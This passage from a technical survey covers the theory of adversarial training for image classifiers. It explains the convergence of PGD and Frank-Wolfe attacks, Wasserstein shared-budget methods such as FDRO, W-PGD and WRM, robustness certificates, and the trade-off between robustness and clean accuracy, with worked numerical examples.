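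1. Let h be the most that the loss can rise from its starting value within S, and let C bound how sharply the loss curves there. A step of size γ then raises the loss by at least γG − γ²C/2.
2. If G is at most C, the choice γ = G/C raises the loss by at least G²/(2C).
3. The rises can't add up to more than h. After t + 1 steps, the smallest gap so far is therefore at most √(2hC/(t + 1)).

A slightly looser bound, max{2h, C}/√(t + 1), also covers the early steps at which G exceeds C. The bound falls with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. With ten steps, the looser bound is at least 0.63h, which guarantees little for a typical training run.

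The constant C grows with the square of the diameter of S. The diameter is 2ε for an ℓ2 ball and 2ε√d for an ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, the diameter is 1 for the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and about 3.5 for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If the gradient changes equally fast in both cases, the bound on C is about twelve times larger for the ℓ∞ limit.

*The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) gives the same rate for a fixed step of 1/√(T + 1), where T is the planned number of steps, and describes the rate as optimal. *Revisiting Projection-Free Optimization for Strongly Convex Constraint Sets* (2018) proves a better rate for round sets such as the ℓ2 ball. With high probability, the gap falls as 1/t if the solver searches for the best step size at every step. The improvement doesn't extend to ℓ∞ balls, which have flat sides.

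For PGD, researchers measure progress by the gradient mapping, which is the distance actually moved in a step divided by α. Lacoste-Julien cites a proof that its smallest value also falls as 1/√t when α is small enough for the curvature of the loss. The bound does not depend on the diameter of S. But the gradient mapping and the Frank-Wolfe gap have different units, so equal rates don't mean the solvers are equally fast. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li, 2026) studies a method between the two, which takes the best linear step within a small ball around the current point. The paper proves a 1/√t rate for the gradient mapping on non-concave problems of this kind, though its rule for the ball's radius requires a projection.

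Attacks on neural networks seldom meet the conditions of these theorems. The PGD result assumes plain gradient steps, but most ℓ∞ attacks use the sign of the gradient and much larger steps. The Frank-Wolfe results assume adaptive or small fixed steps, while attacks use schedules such as 2/(k + 2), for which summing the inequality in step 1 gives a bound that falls only as 1/log t. All the theorems also require a gradient that changes smoothly. Chen and colleagues concede that networks in general do not have one, but cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, makes the loss smoother.

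Even a gap of zero can be misleading, because the gap is a local property and in general is unrelated to the distance to the best solution (*Conditional Gradient Methods*, 2022). If the gradient vanishes at the original image, the gap there is zero and a solver that starts there never moves, even if a harmful change exists elsewhere in S. Gradient masking produces a similar situation.

The case for PGD therefore rests on experiments. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, but noted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist. Public rankings have since added other kinds of attack to catch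 what PGD misses.

### A linear step for a shared budget

With a shared budget, the projection is a real obstacle. Staib and Jegelka stack the changes to all n examples into a matrix with one column per example. They measure each column with the pointwise norm, here called ℓr, and then take the ℓp norm of the resulting list of lengths. Together these form the mixed norm ‖·‖_{p,r}, and the shared budget becomes

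‖X̃ − X‖_{p,r} ≤ n^{1/p} ε

where X holds the original examples and X̃ the altered ones. In the two-input example with p = 2 and ε = 1, the distances 1.342 and 0.447 have an ℓ2 norm of √2, exactly the limit.

If p and r are both 2, the mixed norm is the Frobenius norm, and projection shrinks every change by the same factor. For other combinations, such as p = 2 with ℓ∞ distances, projection is more complicated. Fast algorithms exist, but Staib and Jegelka avoid them because they are hard to implement on a GPU.

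The linear step, on the other hand, has a closed form for every p above 1. Appendix B of their paper derives it by splitting the problem into a choice of direction for each example and a choice of how far to move it:

1. For each example, find the direction vᵢ of length 1 in the ℓr norm that raises the linearised loss most. This is sign(gᵢ) for ℓ∞ and gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₂ for ℓ2, where gᵢ is the example's gradient.
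2. Compute the slope aᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, vᵢ⟩, the rise in loss per unit of distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit it is the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
3. Set the distances εᵢ in proportion to aᵢ^{1/(p−1)}, and scale them so that they use up the budget exactly.
4. Change example i by εᵢvᵢ.

Suppose image A is the four-pixel image with gradient (2, −1, 0.5, −3), and image B has gradient (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Under an ℓ∞ limit, the slopes are 6.5 and 2. With p = 2 and ε = 0.03, every pixel of A moves by 0.0406 and every pixel of B by 0.0125. The linearised loss rises by 0.144 on average, compared with 0.128 if both images had a limit of 0.03. As p grows, the exponent in step 3 approaches zero, the two distances become equal, and the step becomes FGSM.

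### Stored budgets: FDRO and FWDRO

Applying this step to a whole training set would mean computing the gradient of every example before each parameter update. Staib and Jegelka's Algorithm 1 works on small batches instead and stores one number per example, the distance εᵢ that the example may currently move:

1. Set every εᵢ to ε.
2. Draw a batch and add up the p-th powers of its stored budgets. The total is what the batch may spend.
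3. Search for the worst changes to the batch within that total.
4. Replace each stored budget in the batch with the distance that its example has just moved.
5. Update the model's parameters using the altered batch, and return to step 2.

Budget can shift between examples in a batch, while the total over the data set stays the same. The program does not need to store the altered images.

FDRO and FWDRO are two versions of this algorithm that differ in step 3. FDRO, short for fast distributionally robust optimisation, takes a single closed-form linear step and needs about as much computation as FGSM. FWDRO runs several Frank-Wolfe iterations on each batch and recomputes the gradients each time. Staib and Jegelka used 15 iterations in their comparison on handwritten digits, where FWDRO did better than FDRO but neither beat ordinary multi-step adversarial training.

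The batches determine how quickly budget reaches the examples that need it. For example, suppose there is a third image C with the same slope of 2 as B, and the gradients stay fixed. After A and B have shared a batch, their budgets are 0.0406 and 0.0125. If B then shares a batch with C, whose budget is still 0.03, the two split their total evenly and each gets 0.0230. The best division over all three images is 0.0476 for A and 0.0147 for each of the others, so A has to share another batch with them to reach it. With only one example per batch, no exchange is possible, so every budget stays at ε and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. This is consistent with Staib and Jegelka's observation that FDRO trained less stably with small batches.

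Existing theory covers only part of the procedure. For one batch with fixed parameters, Frank-Wolfe has the convergence rate described above, under the same conditions. There is no proof that optimizing over a series of such batches leads to the worst distribution for the whole training set. Staib and Jegelka report that, for fixed parameters, the algorithm raises the loss at every iteration. They know of stronger guarantees for this kind of block-by-block update only when the problem is unconstrained or has a linear constraint, but the mixed-norm limit is curved.

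During training, the parameters also change between visits to an example. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 512, each pass through the data involves about 117 parameter updates. The budget stored for an image therefore reflects how sensitive an older version of the model was to it.

### The sensitivity formula and W-PGD

Bai and colleagues reach nearly the same step from another direction, by asking how fast the worst-case loss rises as ε grows from zero. In the formula that the previous section used to compare budgets, the rise is approximately εΥ. Here Υ is (E[a^q])^{1/q}, where a is an example's slope (the norm of its gradient) and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For small moves, changing example i by a distance rᵢ raises its loss by at most aᵢrᵢ. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, then limits the average rise to εΥ when the average p-th power of the distances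 is at most ε^p. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each example a distance of

rᵢ = ε (aᵢ/Υ)^{q−1}

in its best direction. Since q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), this is the same division of the budget as in Staib and Jegelka's linear step, applied to the whole data set at once. At p = 2, an image with twice the gradient norm moves twice as far.

The formula requires p above 1 and a loss that changes by a limited amount per unit of distance. It doesn't need the gradient to change smoothly, as the convergence theorems do, but it is accurate only for small ε. Bai and colleagues found that even with a pointwise limit, ε = 8/255 was too large for most of the RobustBench networks they examined, and the formula underestimated the worst-case loss.

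W-PGD, short for Wasserstein projected gradient descent, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradients:

1. Compute the gradient of every image at its current position.
2. Move each image a distance of α(aᵢ/Υ)^{q−1} in its best direction.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance D between the altered data set and the original. If D is larger than ε, multiply all the changes by ε/D.

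With p = ∞ and an ℓ∞ distance, step 2 moves every pixel by α, and the method becomes signed PGD. With a finite p, returning to the limit differs from pointwise clipping. Suppose p is 2, the limit is 0.03, and every pixel has moved by 0.08 in image A and by 0.02 in image B. Pointwise clipping would cut A to 0.03 and leave B unchanged. W-PGD scales both by the same factor, to 0.041 and 0.010, so A's change remains four times as large as B's.

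Step 3 in principle requires an optimal transport solver to find the closest matching between altered images and originals. Because this takes a lot of computation, Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version. This pairing is a valid transport plan but may not be the closest one, so it can overestimate D but never underestimate it. The scaled images therefore stay inside the Wasserstein ball, though the attack may use less than its full budget. If no image moves more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, this pairing is optimal and D is exact.

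The loss also affects how W-PGD divides the budget among images. With cross-entropy, a misclassified image often has a large gradient, so W-PGD would use some of the budget on an image the model already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore use the ReDLR loss, which is based on the gap between the score of the correct label and that of the highest-scoring incorrect label. ReDLR is constant for misclassified images, so their gradient is zero and W-PGD doesn't move them any further.

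They designed W-PGD mainly as an attack on trained networks, and the benchmark section covers that use. W-PGD is harder to use in training because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every parameter update. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training images before each batch and keeps a running average. It then gives a batch whose own value is Υ_B a budget of εΥ_B/Υ and runs 20 steps of W-PGD within that budget.

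This approach needs no stored budgets. With fixed parameters and an exact Υ, the batch budgets add up to a permitted attack on the whole training set. But estimating Υ from a tenth of the 40,000 training images takes 4,000 gradients, while 20 attack steps on a batch of 128 images would take 2,560.

### The solvers side by side

In the table, a "pass" is one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the guarantees hold for fixed model parameters.

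| Solver | Constraint | Work per step | Within the limit after each step? | Known guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Pointwise budget | One pass, then rescaling (ℓ2) or clipping (ℓ∞) | Yes, after projection | Gradient mapping falls as 1/√t for smooth losses, plain gradients and small steps; the theorem does not cover signed steps |
| Frank-Wolfe | Pointwise budget | One pass and a closed-form linear step | Yes, without projection | Gap falls as 1/√t for smooth losses and suitable step sizes |
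| FDRO | Shared budget, through stored budgets | One pass over the batch and one mixed-norm linear step | Yes, without projection | Exact within a batch if the loss is linear; none for the whole data set |
| FWDRO | Shared budget, through stored budgets | The same as FDRO, repeated several times per batch | Yes, without projection | Frank-Wolfe rate within a batch; none for the whole data set |
| W-PGD | Shared budget over the whole data set | One pass over all the images, the average Υ and a common rescaling | Yes, after rescaling | One step is accurate to first order for small ε; none for several steps |

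## Theory: gradient ascent with a penalty on distance

The penalty method drops the fixed limit on distance that projected gradient and Frank-Wolfe methods use. In return, if the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty gives the inner problem a single maximum, which gradient ascent can reliably find. Sinha and colleagues based their training method, WRM, on this.

### The surrogate loss and the WRM algorithm

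For one example (x, y), the penalised adversary looks for

φ_γ(θ, x, y) = max over x̃ of [ L(θ, x̃, y) − γ c(x̃, x) ]

Sinha and colleagues call φ_γ the robust surrogate loss, and WRM minimises its average over the training data. With the squared ℓ2 distance as the cost c, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a training example and set x̃ = x.
2. Take several gradient ascent steps on the bracket. A step of size α adds α(∇L(θ, x̃, y) − 2γ(x̃ − x)) to x̃.
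3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ at the final x̃, and take a descent step.

In step 2, the penalty pulls x̃ back harder the further it has moved, so the method needs no projection. Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps in their experiments. The penalty drops out of step 3 because it doesn't depend on θ. The cost can also control where changes occur. For example, an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of the image confines the adversary to that region.

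### When the inner problem has a single peak

A neural network's loss can curve upwards as the input moves, which creates several peaks. The squared-distance penalty curves downwards equally in every direction. If the penalty curves more strongly than the loss ever curves upwards, their sum curves downwards everywhere.

Let κ be the most the gradient ∇L can change per unit of distance. The squared distance has curvature 2, so the bracket has downward curvature of at least 2γ − κ and is strongly concave when γ > κ/2. A strongly concave function has only one maximum, and each gradient ascent step of a suitable size reduces the distance to that maximum by at least a constant factor.

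The threshold for γ depends on how the cost is scaled. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > κ because their theorem assumes a cost with a curvature of at least 1, such as half the squared distance. For the full squared distance, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as γ > κ/2. Using γ > κ there is still safe, but requires a penalty twice as large as necessary.

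Consider a single input at 0 whose loss after a move of z is z + z²/2. The gradient is 1 + z, so κ is 1. The penalised loss is z + z²/2 − γz², which peaks at z = 1/(2γ − 1) if γ is above 0.5:

| Penalty γ | Best move | Squared distance | Move after 15 ascent steps of size 0.25 | Best move if the loss were just z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.500 |
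| 0.6 | 5.000 | 25.000 | 2.683 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | Unbounded | Unbounded | 3.750 | 1.000 |

At γ = 0.5, the penalty exactly cancels the upward curvature, and the solver keeps climbing unless the input range is bounded. Just above that threshold, the achieved budget is very sensitive to the penalty. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.6 multiplies the squared distance by 25. The search also slows down, because each ascent step at γ = 0.6 covers only 5% of the remaining distance to the optimum. After 15 steps, the solver has covered little more than half of the total distance.

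### Convergence of training

Under strong concavity, the worst input is unique and moves smoothly as θ changes. The conditions of Danskin's theorem therefore hold, and the gradient computed at that input in step 3 is the exact gradient of the surrogate loss. Mądry and colleagues could not apply the theorem to their networks because its conditions failed.

Sinha and colleagues' Theorem 2 uses this to show that training converges. Let F(θ) be the average surrogate loss over the data distribution. After T updates with a suitable constant step size,

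average of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8ΛΔ/T) + 2B²η/(γ − κ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest possible value.
- σ² limits the variance of the gradient from one randomly drawn example.
- B limits how fast the gradient with respect to the parameters changes as the input moves, and vice versa.
- Λ limits how fast the gradient of F changes. It equals A + B²/(γ − κ), where A is the corresponding limit for the ordinary loss as θ changes.
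- η is the inner solver's error, measured as the amount by which its penalised loss falls short of the maximum.

Halving the first term takes four times as many updates. The second term does not depend on T, so an inexact inner solver leaves an error that further training can't remove, although the error is small if η is small. If the penalty is on the squared distance, 2γ replaces γ in both terms. With B = 1, κ = 1 and η = 0.01, the second term is then 0.0067 at γ = 2 and 0.1 at γ = 0.6.

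The theorem guarantees a small gradient, which can also occur at a poor solution. If the loss is convex in θ, training approaches the true minimum, but a deep network's loss isn't convex. For convex losses, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't require a concave inner problem. Their bound adds the average inner error to the final error. They expect the same to hold near local minima of non-convex losses. But without concavity, nobody can tell how large the inner error is.

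### What the certificate covers

Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for the true data distribution P₀, from which the n training examples came. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + sₙ(t)

for all values of θ, ρ and γ at once. Here W is the transport cost and sₙ(t) allows for sampling error. The rest of the right-hand side comes from the duality formula, so it is tightest when ρ is the achieved budget.

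In the one-dimensional example with γ = 1, the surrogate loss is 0.5, so the certificate without sampling error is ρ + 0.5. At the achieved budget of ρ = 1, the certificate equals the worst-case loss of 1.5. At ρ = 0.25, the certificate is 0.75 and the worst-case loss is 0.625. At ρ = 4, they are 4.5 and 4.

The certificate bounds the average loss for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, which also limits the error rate. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, because the model gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. A worst-case average cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore means that no distribution in the ball has an error rate above about 14%. The certificate does not guarantee that any particular image is classified correctly.

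Sinha and colleagues also apply duality directly to a test set. The resulting bound covers only those test images, so it needs no sampling term. It also bounds the average loss when an adversary may move each image by a squared distance of up to ρ, since this adversary is weaker than one that can share its budget across images. In principle the test set could be a single image, and a bound below 0.693 would then prove that the model classifies that image correctly after any move within that distance.

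All these bounds require the true maximum in φ_γ, which a solver that stops early underestimates. At γ = 0.6, the 15 steps in the table give a surrogate loss of 1.96, while the true value is 2.5. The shortfall can be checked using strong concavity, which limits it to at most the squared length of the gradient where the solver stops, divided by 2(2γ − κ). Here that limit is 0.54, equal to the actual shortfall.

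By Theorem 4, the achieved budget measured on the training data is close to its value on the true distribution if γ is large enough for strong concavity. The error shrinks as √(d/n) for a model with d parameters.

### Why ReLU networks fall outside the guarantee

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, max(0, u). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so no finite κ limits how fast the gradient changes.

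For example, suppose an input at 0 has the loss max(0, z − 0.1) after a move of z, and γ is 2. The gradient at the start is zero, so gradient ascent never moves. But a move of 0.25 raises the loss by 0.15 and adds a penalty of only 0.125, which is better than staying at 0. Raising γ can't make the penalised loss concave, because its slope still jumps upwards by 1 at z = 0.1. When γ is at least 2.5, staying at 0 maximises the penalised loss, but the general guarantee still doesn't apply.

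The exponential linear unit (ELU) replaces the flat part of ReLU with e^u − 1, so the slope changes gradually. If the loss in the example is ELU(z − 0.1), its slope at the start is about 0.90, and gradient ascent reaches the best move of 0.25. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as ELU for guaranteed robustness.

They also prove that finding the worst change to the input of a ReLU network is NP-hard, by adapting a proof from Katz and colleagues. An algorithm that always found it could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The proof covers changes that keep each input value within a fixed interval, as under an ℓ∞ limit. It shows that some networks are hard, though a particular trained network may be easier. Smooth networks can also be hard if the penalty is small.

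In a small experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained networks to separate points inside a circle from points well outside it. With ELU activations and γ = 2, WRM produced an evenly shaped boundary. With ReLU activations the boundary was lopsided, which fits the theory, but the experiment used only one artificial dataset.

A certificate doesn't have to rely on smoothness. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives one that also covers losses with kinks or unlimited slopes:

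1. For each example, find the largest rise in loss within every distance t.
2. At each t, keep the largest rise over all examples.
3. Plot the result against t^p and draw the lowest concave curve that stays on or above it.
4. Read off the height of that curve at ε^p. The average loss can't rise by more than this under a shared budget of order p.

For the ReLU example with p = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.025, which the adversary can reach by moving a quarter of the mass a distance of 0.2. Estimating the rise from the gradient at the starting point gives 0, and multiplying the steepest slope by ε gives 0.1. For a deep network, step 1 is the same hard search as before, so Chu replaces it with a looser quantity that can be calculated layer by layer. Step 2 makes the bound depend on the most sensitive example at each distance.

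### When the penalty is too small for the guarantee

Nobody knows κ for a large network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that computing a network's maximum slope is NP-hard, and that loose upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reach about a million. Upper bounds on curvature are generally at least as hard to find.

A penalty based on such limits would make the adversary very weak. Where the loss is nearly linear, the best move has length about ‖∇L‖/(2γ), which is less than ‖∇L‖/κ for any γ that satisfies the condition. If κ is a thousand times the length of the gradient, these inputs move by less than 0.001, and training is almost the same as ordinary training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that a penalty small enough to be useful always leaves the inner problem non-concave.

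Sinha and colleagues got more encouraging results with a small ELU network for handwritten digits. At γ ≈ 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, but halving the penalty made it lose strong concavity for over 10% of them. They suggest approximately checking this by computing the curvature of the loss at each training image, though this can miss upward curvature elsewhere along the search path. They acknowledge that their optimisation result applies only to small budgets, and that with larger ones WRM becomes a heuristic like other training methods.

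Below the threshold, separate searches can also waste transport cost. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a loss with two peaks and run gradient ascent with γ = 3 from two starting points:

| Start | End of gradient ascent | Squared distance | Squared distance to the other end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (2.17, 1.98) | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| (1, −1) | (−3.97, −1.99) | 25.7 | 10.3 |

If the two inputs swapped end points, the altered data set and its loss would be the same, but the total squared distance would fall from 36.7 to 28.0. The average penalised loss would rise by about 13, or 5%. The swap is possible only if both inputs have the same label, since the penalty for changing a label is infinite. An exact solver never returns a pairing that a swap would improve. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. One reassigns end points among examples between rounds of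 gradient ascent. The other produces all the moves with a single neural network whose design rules out such pairings.

### The difficulty with an ℓ∞ penalty

The convergence theorem doesn't cover a penalty on the squared ℓ∞ distance, however large γ is. If the largest change to any pixel is 0.03, every other pixel can change by any amount between −0.03 and +0.03 without increasing the penalty. The penalty therefore has no curvature in those directions to offset an upward curve in the loss.

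An ℓ∞ penalty also works badly with gradient steps. Staib and Jegelka point out that its gradient is usually zero for all pixels but one. They infer that k inner steps change only about k pixels, whereas the true worst case changes all of them. This inference seems too strong for plain gradient ascent, because the loss gradient still moves every pixel at each step. The problem, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, is that the penalty affects only a few pixels at a time.

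Suppose the gradient for the earlier four-pixel image stays at (2, −1, 0.5, −3), γ is 50 and the step size is 0.01. The best change moves every pixel by 0.065 in the direction of its gradient's sign. Four steps of gradient ascent instead give a change of (0.04, −0.04, 0.02, −0.03). The fourth pixel's change goes to −0.03, then to −0.06, and back to −0.03, because the penalty acts on it only when its change is the largest.

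Sinha and colleagues offer a proximal algorithm for this case, which handles the loss and the penalty separately:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on the loss alone.
2. Limit the change to every pixel to a common cap b, chosen so that the total amount cut off equals 2γαb.

In the example, 2γα is 1. The first gradient step gives (0.02, −0.01, 0.005, −0.03), and the cap is 0.0167. Capping shrinks the first pixel's change by 0.0033 and the fourth's by 0.0133, and these reductions add up to the cap. With the gradient held fixed, repeating the gradient step and the capping leads to the best change of 0.065. Finding the cap only requires sorting the pixel changes by size. The algorithm is still a heuristic for neural networks, because it can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

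### Statistical guarantees

The sampling term sₙ(t) is the weakest part of Theorem 3. It depends on covering numbers, the number of models needed to approximate every model in a class to a given accuracy on every possible input. For a model with d parameters, the term grows as √(d/n). With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4 before multiplying by the other constants. Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the bound is useless at this size. Sinha and colleagues concede that the sampling term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted their certificates.

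*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) extends such guarantees to more kinds of adversary. The transport cost can be zero up to a distance δ and then rise, so the adversary may move an input farther than δ if this increases the loss enough. An infinite cost beyond δ gives the pointwise budget of ordinary adversarial training. Birrell and Shen assume that the loss lies between 0 and β and has a limited slope, but they don't require a smooth gradient, so the results can apply to ReLU networks.

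Theorem 3.8 concerns the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class can reach. The probability that this minimum differs between the sample and the true distribution by 2Dₙ + u or more is at most exp(−2nu²/β²), where Dₙ measures the complexity of the class. If β = 10, n = 60,000 and u = 0.1, this bound is about 0.000006. By Theorem 3.10, with high probability, the trained model's worst-case loss on the true distribution exceeds the best possible by less than 4Dₙ + u plus the error left by training.

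The bounds do not depend on the size of the adversary's budget, while an earlier bound that Birrell and Shen cite gets worse as the budget shrinks. Robust training also adds little to the complexity term. If the cost beyond δ grows as the q-th power of the extra distance, the effect is similar to adding q parameters to the model, and a pointwise budget adds nothing. But Dₙ still depends on covering numbers over every possible input, so it can be very large for deep networks. The theorems also take the training error as given and do not show how to find the worst inputs. Theorem 4.3 covers classifiers trained against an adversary that can also give difficult examples more weight.

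Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study an idealised problem in which the learner can choose any classifier, not just a neural network. The loss is one minus the probability given to the correct label, and the adversary is penalised for the distance it moves each point. They use a penalty because a fixed limit on distance can make the best achievable loss jump when the data change slightly. For example, suppose three equally common classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. It can move all three to (0, 0), where the learner can only guess, so the error rate is 2/3. If the third point starts slightly further to the left, the adversary can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the error rate drops to 1/3. Kim and Kwon avoid such jumps by assuming that the cost is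 strictly convex, which is true of the squared ℓ2 distance but not the squared ℓ∞ distance.

Under further conditions, they prove that the best worst-case loss on a random sample of size n is approximately normally distributed around its own mean, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. That mean can differ from the value for the true distribution, so a confidence interval based on this theorem alone could be centred on the wrong value. A second theorem centres the distribution on the true value, but it applies only when random noise is added to the data. Both theorems require a related transport problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with continuous, connected distributions, except in a degenerate case.

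They also bound how much worse a classifier fitted to the sample performs against the adversary than the best possible classifier. For inputs with three or more dimensions, their general bound on the expected gap shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is now the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784, so halving the bound would take 2^784 times as much data. The bound shrinks faster if the images occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the input space.

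## Theory: why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Networks trained against worst-case inputs usually classify unaltered inputs less accurately than ordinarily trained networks do. Sometimes the data make this loss unavoidable, because no classifier could do well on both kinds of input. In other cases a better classifier exists, but the chosen type of model can't represent it or the training method doesn't find it. Theorists isolate the unavoidable loss by assuming unlimited training data and asking what the best possible classifier could achieve.

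### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a case where the data force a trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p (not the order of a Wasserstein distance here) and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

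Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

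Theorem 2.1 covers every possible classifier. If the clean error is at most e and the adversary's limit is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

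The proof compares two groups of examples:

1. Take an example whose strong feature is right, and let the adversary reverse its weak features. It now looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
2. The classifier treats the two alike, so it is right on the attacked examples only as often as it is wrong on the unaltered ones.
3. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with a total error of 1% is wrong on at most a fifth of them.
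4. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples in step 1, which make up 95% of the data. That gives 19%. Making its errors on other examples would gain it less.

More data can't remove the trade-off, because the bound also holds for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The training method still determines which end of the trade-off a model reaches. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a linear support vector machine with unlimited data, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while robust training gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

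### Whether image data force a trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image collections are different. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value. Changing each pixel value in both images by up to the usual limit of 8/255 can close a gap of only about 0.063.

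Their Theorem 4.2 shows that if whole classes are separated in this way, a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier labels each input by the class that contains the nearest point. After a move of less than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

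The theorem covers every image that could occur, but separation was measured only on a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is serious. In the strong-and-weak-feature example, any two of 60,000 sampled examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, so the sample would easily pass the separation test even though the trade-off is provable. In a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about one attacked image in ten no longer fitted its label, which also suggests that image classes come closer together than the sampled images do.

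Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. The robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of them. The training methods therefore probably cause part of the loss, but these experiments can't show that they cause all of it.

### The TRADES loss

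Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, the 50% robust error consists of 10% clean error and 40% boundary error.

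This split holds for any classifier, so it doesn't imply a trade-off. A trade-off arises when reducing one part increases the other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie on a line and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

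Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + β × max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, and β (1/λ in the paper) sets the balance between the two terms. The first term compares the output on the clean input with the label. The second compares the outputs on the clean and altered inputs, so it can also use unlabelled data. Mądry and colleagues' loss, by contrast, has only one term, which compares the output on the altered input with the label.

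Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on the altered one. With cross-entropy, the first term is 0.105 and the maximum in the second is 0.551. The total loss is 0.66 at β = 1 and 3.41 at β = 6, and the second term makes up 97% of the latter.

For two classes, Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that a closely related expression is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. They also show that this excess comes arbitrarily close to the bound for some data distributions, so no tighter bound holds in general. For deep networks the method is partly heuristic, because β replaces a transformation in the bound and PGD only approximates the maximum. PGD has to start from the image plus a little random noise, because the two outputs are identical at the original image and the gradient there is zero.

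In the strip example, a very small β leads to the classifier that follows the strips, and a very large β leads to the constant classifier. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6%. Bai, He and colleagues later extended the TRADES loss to adversaries with a shared budget.

### A Pareto curve for a Wasserstein adversary

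A weight such as β selects one compromise. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) calculate all the best compromises for several simple types of model. Their adversary has a shared budget ε of order 2 and starts from the true data distribution. The standard risk (SR) is the average loss on the true distribution, and the adversarial risk (AR) is the average loss on the worst permitted one. A model is on the Pareto curve if no other model of its type lowers one risk without raising the other.

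For linear regression with prediction xᵀθ, squared loss and ℓ2 distances, the adversarial risk has an exact formula:

AR(θ) = (√SR(θ) + ε‖θ‖₂)²

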